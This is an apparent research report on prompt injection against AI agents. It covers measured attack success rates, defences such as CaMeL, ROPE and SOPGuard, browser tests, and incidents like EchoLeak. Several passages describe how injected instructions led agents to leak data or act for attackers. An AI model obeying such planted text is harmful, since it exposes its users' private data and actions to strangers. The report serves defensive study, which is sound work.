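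GPT-5 followed 26.3% of injections, compared with 8.4% for the much weaker GPT-5-Nano. It often carried out an injected instruction as if it were a normal preliminary step, then did the user's task. It completed that task in 94.3% of attacked runs, so a user who checked only whether the work was done would rarely have noticed anything wrong. Across the models, higher scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test were only weakly associated with lower attack success rates (correlation of −0.28).

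Training seems to explain more. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did equally well on the tasks when there was no attack, but the judge found that only 12.6% of injections succeeded against GPT-5.4. Between those two models, OpenAI had begun using early versions of GPT-Red in training, starting with GPT-5.3. This fits the idea that resistance has to be taught, but the gap was smaller in the automatic checks (25.8% against 19.6%), and the models differ in other ways.

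INFUSE is less useful for estimating how often current agents fail, because it did not include Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra and its results depended heavily on the software around the model. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks using two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex CLI, only 22.4% worked again.

### Filters and lists of sites

A content filter is usually a separate model that reads a page or email before the agent does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. Developers can add one without retraining the agent. Nguyen and colleagues compared two filters with some simpler defences, using 20 attacks and a few tasks on which agents were especially vulnerable.

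| Defence | Average attack success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 58.2% |
| Filter: Llama Guard | 44.0% |
| Filter: Qwen Guard | 43.8% |
| Rewording outside text before the agent reads it | 41.9% |
| Labelling outside text | 25.7% |
| Warning the agent about injections in its instructions | 14.3% |

A plain warning worked far better than either filter. Both filters were designed to catch harmful conversations, so a filter built to catch injections might do better. The warning also affected the task completion rate, which fell by 16.9 percentage points for Gemma 3 12B and rose by 42.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

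Filters also have trouble with false alarms, because most of what an agent reads is harmless. If one page in 10,000 contains an injection, a filter that catches 99% of injections but wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages will block about 100 harmless pages for every attack it stops. The developer can make the filter less sensitive, but then more attacks get through. Email filters face the same trade-off and manage it well, though they have had decades of reported spam and phishing to learn from.

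Browsers also protect people from phishing with lists of dangerous sites. Eric Lawrence works on Microsoft's SmartScreen, which blocks sites involved in phishing, malware and technical support scams. He writes on his blog, text/plain, that agents should use such lists too, but calls them "wildly insufficient" against injection. New bad sites appear every second, and he thinks it very unlikely that anyone would currently recognise a site as carrying an injection.

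Blocklists work well against phishing because a phishing page usually has to imitate another page, such as a bank's login, and stay online while victims arrive. Someone can notice the imitation and report it, and listing the page then protects later visitors. But an injection may be a single comment on a popular site, perhaps invisible to human readers. Few people would report it, and blocking the whole site would be excessive.

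A list of trusted sites would also fail, because even reputable sites carry text written by strangers. SmartScreen's closest equivalent is only a list of high-traffic sites that are unlikely to host the threats it checks for.

### From one attack to hundreds

The risk to a user depends on how many attacks the agent meets. If each exposure to an attack succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all n exposures fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

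1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's tests) | 32% | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's tests) | 2% | 19% | 88% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attack success rate of 1% is realistic. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic measured that rate against an attacker who combined several known techniques, and describes it as still a meaningful risk. Reducing the rate to 0.1% makes a user much safer over 100 attacks, but the benefit disappears if the agent then meets ten times as many.

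In practice, attempts aren't independent. If they were, Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 4.7% for one attempt would imply 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but Gray Swan measured 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly impossible, and repeated attempts achieve little against the hard ones. In an extreme case, a 1% rate could mean that attacks always work in one scenario out of 100 and never in the others. An attacker who tried one randomly chosen scenario 100 times would still have only a 1% chance of success. For a given average rate, such differences between scenarios always make the formula overestimate the chance that repeated attempts succeed.

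The formula also counts only exposures to attacks. Anthropic points out that every web page an agent visits could carry an injection, but most pages don't. Suppose one page in 10,000 does, and 1% of those injections work. If an agent reads 100 pages a day, the chance that at least one injection succeeds within a year is about 3.6%. An individual user might accept that risk, especially if most successful attacks did little harm. Among a million such users, about 36,000 would still fall victim each year.

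The risk can also be much higher than the average success rate, because attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Suppose that out of 1,000 different malicious emails, two work half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.1%. But an attacker who tests them on a private copy of the agent can find one that works and send it to 100 users, and about 50 of their agents will obey it. Attackers have beaten many published defences by adapting to them. In a public contest cited by Nguyen and colleagues, attackers succeeded against all 13 models, including some with defences already in use.

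The success rate would have to be far lower than today's published figures for injection to be rare enough to ignore. Keeping the chance of any success below 1% over 1,000 exposures would require a rate of about one in 100,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, a tester would need to run around 300,000 independent attacks without a success, about 18 times as many as in OpenAI's bulk test of dots. The result would only apply to attackers no better than the one in the test.

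Making injection as manageable as phishing is a more realistic aim, and by one measure the best agents may already have achieved it. In the San Diego hospital trial, between 1.8% and 30.8% of employees fell for each simulated phishing email, while GPT-6 Astra failed against 0.21% of OpenAI's injections. The comparison is loose because the trial counted clicks and OpenAI counted harmful actions, but it gives no reason to think that a well-trained agent must be easier to fool than an office worker. The mail provider's filters also help protect an agent that reads email.

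Prompt injection still differs from phishing because an injection that fools one agent may also work on thousands of copies. Adversarial training makes such an injection harder to find, but does not limit what the agents can do once an attacker has found it.

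## Experiments on agents whose actions are restricted

A developer that can't train an agent to resist every injection can still limit in advance what a successful injection can make it do. Tighter limits also make an agent less useful, so researchers who test restricted agents report both the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Rules of thumb

The best-known rule, which aims to prevent data theft, comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). It warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. A thief needs all three, so removing any one prevents the theft. Blocking every way to send information out is hard, because stolen data can leave in the address of an image that the agent loads or a link that the user clicks. Willison observed that vendors had promptly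 fixed almost all the attacks reported against their products, usually by blocking the route the data took, but those fixes don't protect people who connect tools from several companies themselves.

The resignation letter didn't require any private data, so this rule would not have prevented it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers such cases by counting any action that changes something, as well as sending information out. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

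- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

Meta illustrates the rule with three versions of an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot. The first reads only messages from trusted senders, so it can't deal with a new customer. The second reads everything but has no access to sensitive data, so it can't work in a real inbox. The third reads the real inbox but can write only to trusted recipients unless a person checks the draft. It might still send the resignation letter, because most people would count their chief executive as a trusted recipient. Only a check on every draft would prevent that, and Meta acknowledges that users may approve a warning blindly.

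Under the rule David C prefers, a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading. This would stop the letter without a list of recipients. A stranger can't send mail from the user's account, so an agent that had read the stranger's email couldn't either. But the agent also couldn't set the out-of-office reply. If it had read messages from a hundred people, it would keep only the privileges that all hundred share, which are almost none. An agent can be useful under this rule only if the part that acts is separate from the part that reads.

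### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues presented CaMeL, an agent built from separate parts. Willison (2025) welcomed it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as an exception to two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress".

Suppose a user types, "Send Dana the file she asks for in her latest email." A planning model reads this request and a description of the available tools, but not the email. It then writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. A simplified version might look like this:

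```
email = latest_email(sender="Dana")
name = ask_reader("Which file does this ask for?", email)
file = find_file(name)
send_email(to=address_book("Dana"), attachment=file)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the planning model. For the second line, it gives the email and the question to a different model, the reader. As TechSpot explains, the reader has no tools, so a trick in the email can't make it take action. The reader can only return an answer, such as "budget.xlsx".

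The interpreter also records where each value came from and who may read it, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026). In this example, the file's name comes from Dana's email, the file from the user's drive and the address from the user's address book. Before the last line runs, a security policy written in ordinary code checks these records. If Dana may read the file, the message goes out. Otherwise the interpreter can block it or ask the user.

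Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the user's password resets to a stranger. The reader might follow it, but the program has no line that forwards anything. The reader can at most return the wrong file name, such as "salaries.xlsx". The message would still be addressed to Dana, and the policy would block it unless she was allowed to see salaries. Because CaMeL is a form of containment, a criminal who had taken over Dana's account could get any file she is allowed to read, but nothing else.

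The drawback is that the planning model has to write every necessary step in advance. If Dana's email asked for "the file from yesterday's thread", the program would have no code for opening that thread. The email's content can affect which planned steps the program takes, but it can't add new ones. The planning model also needs the format of each tool's output in advance, because it writes the code that handles the output before receiving it.

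### What CaMeL gains and loses

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office, chat, banking and travel software. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo to teams of agents, in which one agent takes the user's request and delegates parts of it to others. They ran 949 attacks on each model without CaMeL, then repeated them with every agent using CaMeL.

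| Model | Attack success rate without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The few attacks that still worked all passed from one agent to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with a request to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. They planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent copied this instruction into a message to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's request, so the notification agent sent that email too. When the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, no attack succeeded.

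Few attacks succeeded against the newest models even without CaMeL, and none succeeded against GPT-5.5. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn, though, that attackers who adapt to the model might do better than the test's ready-made attacks. For a model like GPT-5.5, CaMeL is mainly useful against attacks that nobody has tried yet.

The loss of usefulness was easier to see. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a test of multi-step professional work, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Stronger models seem to be better at writing a plan in advance, so the loss from this kind of restriction may keep shrinking as models improve.

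CaMeL has done worse in tests by researchers with rival designs. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The SecureClaw system, which lets an agent choose each step after seeing the result of the last, completed 59, and its attack success rate was low, though not as low as CaMeL's. On AgentDyn, the set of open-ended tasks that includes helpful instructions in outside text, CaMeL completed no tasks with any of four older models. These researchers may not have set up a competitor's system as well as possible, but CaMeL does worst where the right next step depends on something the agent has yet to read, which is consistent with its design.

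CaMeL's security also depends on its policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that with the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on one model. With the checks on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. One of the test's requests was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the checks off, the planning model wrote a loop that turned each instruction in the file into a tool call, which gave control to whoever had written the file.

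Restricting an agent also takes more computing. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a CaMeL-style agent that operates a computer through its screen, with an overhead of 1.88 times the tokens an unprotected agent uses. The overhead was 29.6 times for a version based on Fides, a related design that calls its planner again at every step. Planning once uses far fewer tokens, but it prevents the agent from changing course.

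### Checking the values instead of fixing the plan

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent read everything and choose its own steps. Its code intervenes only when the agent tries to change something or send data out, and it checks the values that could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment.

Before the agent starts, a separate model called the router reads the user's request but no outside content. For each sensitive value, the router selects a rule about where the value may come from. Code then enforces this rule, which may allow values from the request itself, from a source that the user named and the platform can authenticate, or from the user's own protected records. In one test, the user asked the agent to summarise a document that Lily had shared and email the summary back to her. The code accepted Lily's address because it appeared in a message that really came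 from her. It would have refused an address that appeared only on a web page.

Rewording an injection helps an attacker little, because the code checks only where a value appears, whatever reason is given for using it. Ma and colleagues tested this with AutoDojo, which keeps rewriting an injection until it works. The success rate of attacks on ROPE barely changed. On one model, the rate rose from 7.1% to 28.5% for attacks on DRIFT, a defence in which a language model judges whether an action fits the user's intent.

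On AgentDyn with GPT-4o-mini, ROPE reduced the success rate of standard attacks from 49.6% to 0.3%. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%, a loss of about a fifth. With DRIFT, the best of the other strong defences, the agent completed only 18.3%. Three of ROPE's designers also helped to create AgentDyn. The agents in these tests ran on models that are now old, so the figures are a better guide to how the defences compare than to how much a current agent would lose.

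ROPE's guarantee holds only if the platform reports accurately who wrote what, and if the designers have listed every value that could do harm. The router is another weak point because it can misjudge the request, even though it can't read an injection. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router. When they substituted the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash, it relaxed the default rules 67 times over 60 tasks, and the attack success rate rose to 5.8%. Forbidding any relaxation brought the rate to zero with every router they tried, but with the cheaper routers the agent then completed only 15% to 18% of its tasks.

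### The unpaid electricity bill

One of ROPE's failures involved no attacker. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it. The agent found the bill and tried to send money to the account listed on it. ROPE blocked the payment because the account number appeared only in the bill, and the code could not distinguish a real bill from a forged one.

ROPE usually interfered with tasks because the value the agent needed appeared only in content that an attacker could have written. In the runs without attacks, this was true of 83 of the 96 failed tasks that included at least one blocked action.

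Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, tried to reduce such losses without a router. Their code checks whether a tool returned a value in a labelled field, such as an email's sender, or in free text, where an injected address usually appears. It accepts an address from the sender field and refuses one that appears only in the body of the message. Under AgentDojo's standard attack, no action reached an attacker's target in any of 12 combinations of model and setting. The checks added less than half a second per task, compared with up to 22.7 seconds for three earlier defences.

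A check this strict refuses some legitimate actions, so Lim and colleagues let a language model override some of the refusals. In one version, the model approved a transfer to an attacker's account because the user had asked the agent to pay a bill. The full system first removes passages that match known patterns of injection and bars the model from approving any target found in them. This worked in the tests, but an attacker who found wording outside those patterns could still get the model to consider a request.

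*The LLMbda Calculus* reports that four independently built systems, including the original CaMeL, have trouble with the same kind of case. In CaMeL's evaluation, only two attacks succeeded, and one was a payment directed by a document. As with the travel refund, real and false cases look the same, so a stricter check won't help without a better source.

After the first payment, there is often a good source for the account number. ROPE can accept the number from the user's own payment records, so next month's bill could go through if the number hasn't changed. Such restrictions therefore limit an agent most when its user deals with someone new.

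ROPE also failed to block 51 attacks across all the standard tests. In 23 of them, the agent only recommended a hotel that an attacker had promoted. In another 21, the agent put harmful content into something it was allowed to send. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague, Alice, a summary of an article, and an instruction in the article made the agent send her a suspicious link as well. The code didn't block this because the recipient was correct and it doesn't check what a message says. Alice would then receive the link from someone she trusts. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by content that the attacker could write.

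### Restricting an agent by website

For agentic browsers, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the agent. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation, counting each file as an origin of its own. The list would determine which requests the agent may make:

- With no origin on the list, the agent may send requests anywhere.
- With one, it may send requests only to that origin.
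- With several, it may send none, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model's output.

Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a kettle from the cheaper of two shops. The conversation starts empty, so the agent can open the first shop and look up the price. That shop is now on the list, so the agent can't open the second one. If the user attached both pages to the conversation, the agent could compare the prices but couldn't then buy anything. Starting with a web search wouldn't work either. Trail of Bits would count the search as several origins because the results come from many sites, so the agent could read the results but not open them.

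A designer could avoid this problem by splitting the job between sessions. One session reads the first shop's page and returns only a number, and a second does the same for the other shop. Ordinary code compares the numbers, and a fresh session opens the cheaper shop to buy the kettle. A malicious review at one shop then can't send the agent to a third site or affect what it does at the other shop. It could still make the agent report a false price or order the wrong kettle. The purchase would also fail if the shop sent customers to a payment company on another origin, as many do, unless the designer allowed an exception.

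This rule is simple enough for code to enforce with certainty, but it would stop an agentic browser from doing much of what people want. Trail of Bits itself lists it among ideas that need more research. Google has taken a looser approach in Chrome, whose agent may interact only with origins relevant to the task.

SOPGuard tracks data instead of restricting the agent's visits. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added it to BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser. SOPGuard labels what the agent reads on a page with that page's origin. Text the agent derives from this material, such as a summary, inherits the labels. Before the agent writes labelled text into a page with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In the kettle example, the agent could visit both shops and compare them freely. The user would see a warning only if the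 agent tried to enter something from the first shop's site into the second's.

Wang and colleagues tested SOPGuard by having an agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then visit a public site containing an injection that asked for that information. When BrowserOS ran on GPT-5.4 without SOPGuard, hand-written injections worked between 3% and 100% of the time, depending on the pair of sites. With SOPGuard, no data passed between sites without the user's approval. On four sets of ordinary tasks, they found no detectable loss in performance with SOPGuard, but the tasks took between 2.07% and 5.79% longer.

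SOPGuard also prevented leaks that happened without any attack. In one test, a private page appeared in a frame inside a public one, and the user asked the agent to summarise the page and enter the summary in a text box. Without SOPGuard, BrowserOS copied the private data every time. A filter that looks for injections could not have prevented this, because the page contained none. One such filter, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of contaminated pages, but it wrongly flagged between 6% and 44% of clean ones, depending on the site.

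SOPGuard gives a weaker assurance than the Trail of Bits rule, although it appears to add little burden in these results. It compares labels deterministically, but it relies on the agent's own model to identify which earlier material went into a new piece of text. If the model overlooks a source, data from that source can cross between sites without a warning. The labels' average overlap with the correct ones was at least 0.955 out of 1 for GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, and lower for a smaller model. Wang and colleagues could have avoided this dependence on the model by labelling each new text with every site the agent had visited, but users would then have faced constant false alarms. SOPGuard also covers less, because it checks what the agent writes into a page, while the Trail of Bits rule applies to every request, including one that hides data in a web address.

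### Substitutes for reading the page

Each of these designs makes an agent safer by making it less general. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, highlights a paper in which 11 researchers acknowledge that their designs "explicitly prevent" agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". Switching from plugins to HTML5 involved no comparable loss of function, since people could still watch the same film. An equivalent of HTML5 for agents would let websites give an agent a price or take its order without making it interpret text from strangers.

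Software can already do some jobs through fixed interfaces. For example, an airline can let software request the fares for a given date and receive a list of numbers. But someone has to build a connection for every service, and each interface supports only the requests its designer anticipated.

Trail of Bits recommends tools dedicated to a single service, such as one for Gmail, as a short-term measure. Such a tool gives an attacker fewer actions to exploit than a general ability to open any page. However, an agent might need dozens of them and would work poorly with new or uncommon services. A Gmail tool also has to return the text of emails, so the agent still reads untrusted content.

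The most ambitious candidate is WebMCP, a proposed web standard described by Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's site for web developers. A site that uses it declares tools, such as one for filtering results and one for checking out. Each tool has defined inputs and outputs, so the agent doesn't have to work out what a button does. Chrome began a public trial with version 149, and the proposal is still changing. It suits structured forms, travel bookings and finding the right page in a customer support system. An agent has to visit a site to find out whether it offers tools, and owners of complicated sites will probably have to rewrite parts of them.

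WebMCP could make agents more reliable, but it does not keep strangers' text away from them. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns agent developers of two attacks that use WebMCP tools. A malicious site can hide instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description, all of which the agent may read before it uses the tool. An honest site's tool can also return text that someone else wrote, such as a user's comment containing an injection. Chrome advises developers to limit which sites the agent can interact with, reject overlong responses and ask the user to confirm actions. An agent reading ordinary web pages needs much the same precautions.

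Websites can attach labels to their tools. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes one for tools that return untrusted content, one for actions with serious consequences, such as transferring money, and one for tools that change nothing. These labels can help an agent decide when to be careful, but a malicious site can omit a warning or label a harmful tool as harmless. Chrome also suggests limiting a tool's description to 500 characters, but an instruction to forward a user's email would fit within that limit.

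WebMCP may be more useful for containing vulnerable agents than for replacing them. CaMeL could complete a reasonable share of tasks only after Peters-Gill and colleagues added the format of every tool's output to its description. Under WebMCP, sites are supposed to declare that format themselves. Clearly labelled fields would also help SPILLWAY, which relies on them to tell a real recipient from an address in somebody's message. But SPILLWAY depends on tool providers filling in those fields honestly, and on the open web the provider could be the attacker.

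How much a substitute could take over depends on what the user wants from the text.

| Task | Possible substitute | What it would leave unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting an out-of-office reply | A form filled in with the user's own words | No text from strangers is involved |
| Comparing prices and buying | Tools that return prices and product numbers in fixed fields | False values, and customer reviews if the user wants them considered |
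| Renewing a parking permit | A council tool that takes the application directly | Councils that don't build one |
| Paying a new supplier | A verified register of account numbers, or bills with a digital signature | Suppliers that aren't registered or don't sign their bills |
| Answering strangers' emails | A contact form with fixed choices | Any question the form doesn't anticipate |
| Summarising an inbox | None, because the user wants to know what the text says | A model without tools can write the summary, but an email can make it misleading |

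The tasks near the top of the table are the best candidates for replacement, and many are things people would pay an agent to do. A shop has a reason to build the necessary tools if agents bring it customers, much as publishers had a reason to rewrite their pages once phones couldn't play Flash. Such tools wouldn't solve the problem for the tasks at the bottom. A contact form can ask for an order number and offer a menu of complaints, but most companies also want to hear about problems that aren't listed. Once they add a box for free text, the agent that reads it is open to injection again.

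## What tests and incidents show about agents in use

Most of the restricted agents described so far are research prototypes. Companies set their own limits on the agents people use every day, and those limits vary widely. Outside researchers have tested several products and demonstrated attacks on some of them. Criminals have attacked agents too, but the known cases are far fewer than researchers' demonstrations.

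### Seven agentic browsers

Two computer scientists at the University of Washington tested seven agentic browsers in late January and early February 2026. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, wanted to know whether the agents respected the same-origin policy. They asked three groups of questions about each product:

- What does the agent read? They checked embedded pages, other tabs, hidden text and pages personalised for the user.
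- What does it do? They checked whether it read what the user had typed, filled in forms and obeyed instructions on a page.
- What does it remember? They checked whether information from one site turned up in later conversations about another.

The test pages were about an imaginary person called Alice. One page said that Alice likes cats, and contained a frame showing a page from a different site, which said that she likes horses. Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent which animals Alice likes. An agent that mentioned horses must have read the page in the frame. When an agent failed to carry out a request, the researchers repeated it at least three times in new chats.

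For the last column of the table, they put plain instructions on a page and asked the agent to take any actions the page specified. "Yes" means the agent did so at least once.

| Product | Reads an embedded page from another site | Reads what the user has typed | Fills in a form when the user asks | Follows instructions on a page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes, including passwords | Yes | Yes |
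| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Yes | With permission | With permission |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes, including passwords | Yes | No |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

An attacker can steal data across sites only if the agent can read one site's content and enter it into another. Four products could do both: Atlas in Agent Mode, Claude for Chrome, Chrome with Gemini and Comet.

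Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the whole theft only on Atlas. Their test page got the agent to copy text from another site's embedded page and submit it through a form. The attack also worked in reverse, with the embedded page stealing from the page around it. This is more worrying because sites with private information usually don't let other sites embed them, but many carry adverts. The University of Washington compares it to an advert on an email site taking information from the user's emails.

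The other three agents refused to follow the instructions on the test page. Roesner and Kohlbrenner weren't trying to develop sophisticated injections, so a better attack might have succeeded. A "no" in the table is weaker evidence than a "yes" because the agent may lack the ability or its model may have declined to use it.

Edge with Copilot shows how much an agent's risk depends on its combination of abilities. It was the only product tested that read tabs from different sites without asking the user, but it couldn't enter anything into a page, so an injection could do little. The study, partly funded by gifts from Microsoft, ranks Edge among the safer products. Roesner and Kohlbrenner have published their test pages, so others can check that result.

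Firefox AI Mode was the least risky product and the most limited. Its model receives a page's text only when the user clicks a button to summarise the page. Firefox leaves out embedded pages and shows the user exactly what it sends. Someone renewing a parking permit could use it to summarise the council's instructions, but would have to fill in the form themselves.

The researchers gave all seven companies more than 60 days' notice before publishing. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent thoughtful replies. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete injection attack. According to the university, Perplexity also declined it, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond.

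### A browser rule that depends on a model

The demonstration used a simplified injection, so OpenAI's objection is reasonable if the question is whether a criminal could have robbed an Atlas user that day. Roesner and Kohlbrenner instead assumed that some injection would eventually succeed, and examined what protections would remain when it did.

In an ordinary browser, the same-origin policy compares the pages' addresses and would stop a malicious page from reading the user's email. An agent that reads both pages and types into one of them bypasses this check, so the theft succeeds unless the model refuses to take part. Roesner and Kohlbrenner therefore argue that the policy becomes only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection.

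GPT-6 Astra's resistance to prompt injection is much weaker than the barrier browsers keep between websites. In laboratory tests, 0.21% of attacks succeeded, or about one in 500. That is a very good result for a model, but a barrier between websites that failed as often would count as a serious browser bug.

The same weakness could let an attacker act on another site. Claude for Chrome can run its own code inside any page, and Roesner and Kohlbrenner got it to alter a page by following instructions from a different site embedded in that page. They had no working injection for this test, and Claude made the change only after the user confirmed.

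Information can also cross between sites without an injection. When the researchers asked Comet about Alice, it combined facts from pages on two different sites. Mixing facts about animals is harmless, but a user might visit a fake bank site that lists a false phone number. The agent might identify the site as a fraud at the time, yet give the user that number weeks later because it no longer has a record of the source. Even a model that never obeyed injected instructions could make this mistake.

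Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommended that people avoid agentic browsers for now. In their slightly milder advice to users, they urge particular caution with Claude for Chrome because it can run code in pages.

### What has changed since the tests

In the study's early experiments, Gemini couldn't enter text into a page in Chrome. In late January, while the study was still running, Google released Auto Browse, a feature that let Gemini do so, and Chrome joined the products that met the conditions for theft.

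OpenAI has since closed Atlas, the only product on which the researchers demonstrated the full attack. Anthropic has released several models that resist injection much better in laboratory tests, which probably makes Claude for Chrome harder to attack this way. But resisting injection better doesn't reduce what an agent can read, so the argument about the same-origin policy still applies to any product that kept the same access.

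Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that researchers at Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome in July. They could use another browser extension to make Claude read a user's Gmail, Google Docs and calendar, because Claude's extension did not check whether the command to start a built-in task had come from the user. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for anyone who had allowed Claude to act without asking. A better model wouldn't have helped, because the mistake was in ordinary code and involved no injected text. Agents are new software with a lot of access, so they can be confused deputies in ways unrelated to language models.

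### EchoLeak and office software

Someone who never installs an agentic browser may still depend on an agent at work, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot had a flaw called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

Researchers at Aim Security showed that an attacker could steal company data by emailing an employee. Copilot could read the email while looking for material relevant to its work, follow the instructions in it, collect other company data and send that data to the attacker in a web request. The employee didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper on the case, calls it the first real-world zero-click injection exploit in a production system. "Real-world" describes the product and doesn't mean that criminals used the attack.

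*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its hosted service and reported no known use of it against customers.

The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar demonstration against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when connected to a user's Gmail. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The stolen data would have been sent from OpenAI's servers instead of the user's computer, so an employer monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing.

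Both products had all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and an office assistant needs at least two of them, private data and strangers' email, to be useful. Google sells a similar assistant, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that a company can't solve indirect prompt injection once and move on. Microsoft and OpenAI fixed these two leaks, but others may remain.

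### Injections on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) give the most detailed count of injections on public websites in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive's October 2025 snapshot, for thousands of phrases typical of injections. They checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one in 124,000 of the addresses searched.

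Few of these instructions were meant to steal from anyone. The websites' owners had planted about four in five of them, and they usually targeted programs that collect web content. Some prohibited the reuse of personal information or copyrighted text. Others were meant to make the programs produce nonsense or reveal that they were AIs.

Khodayari and colleagues added examples from two services that scan internet-connected computers, which brought the total to 15,387. Only 13 of these were attempts to extract information, and nine of those targeted only the AI system's own instructions. Another 1,521 were promotional, such as demands for a favourable review.

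At the measured rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would meet an injection about once every three and a half years, and the injection would probably be harmless. That rate is about a twelfth of the one in 10,000 pages used earlier to illustrate a user's yearly risk. But real browsing isn't random. Injections were rarer on the most popular sites, and some kinds of site, such as job listings and shops, had higher rates than others of similar popularity.

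The researchers also asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections from the collection. Small models followed the injection in 4.2% of trials, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. The models only wrote summaries, so the result doesn't show how often an agent with tools would take a harmful action. It does suggest that most injections on the web today are poor.

The scan would have missed more skilled injections because it looked for explicit phrases. The email about a company restructuring that OpenAI tested, for example, might not have contained any such phrases. The scan also couldn't detect injections in private email, on pages behind a login, or on sites that show them only to AI agents. Its count is therefore a minimum for crude injections and gives little indication of how many skilled ones exist.

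Google searched the same archive and published similar results in April 2026. It found pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI agents away, plus a small number of injections meant to steal data or delete files. Most of those looked like experiments by individual website owners, and Google saw no significant use of the advanced attacks that researchers had published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't give the counts, so the increase may be from a very low base.

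Injections are more common where they offer a direct reward. A job applicant, for example, can add hidden text to a CV in minutes and might get an interview out of it. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ. About 1% contained hidden text meant to influence screening software. In more than 90% of those, the hidden text was only material such as lists of skills, which is closer to padding a CV than to giving a model instructions. Fewer than one CV in 1,000 therefore had hidden instructions, but this could still be many times the rate on the open web. The share of CVs with hidden text rose sharply at times in 2024, then fell slightly in the most recent year.

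### Attacks outside the laboratory

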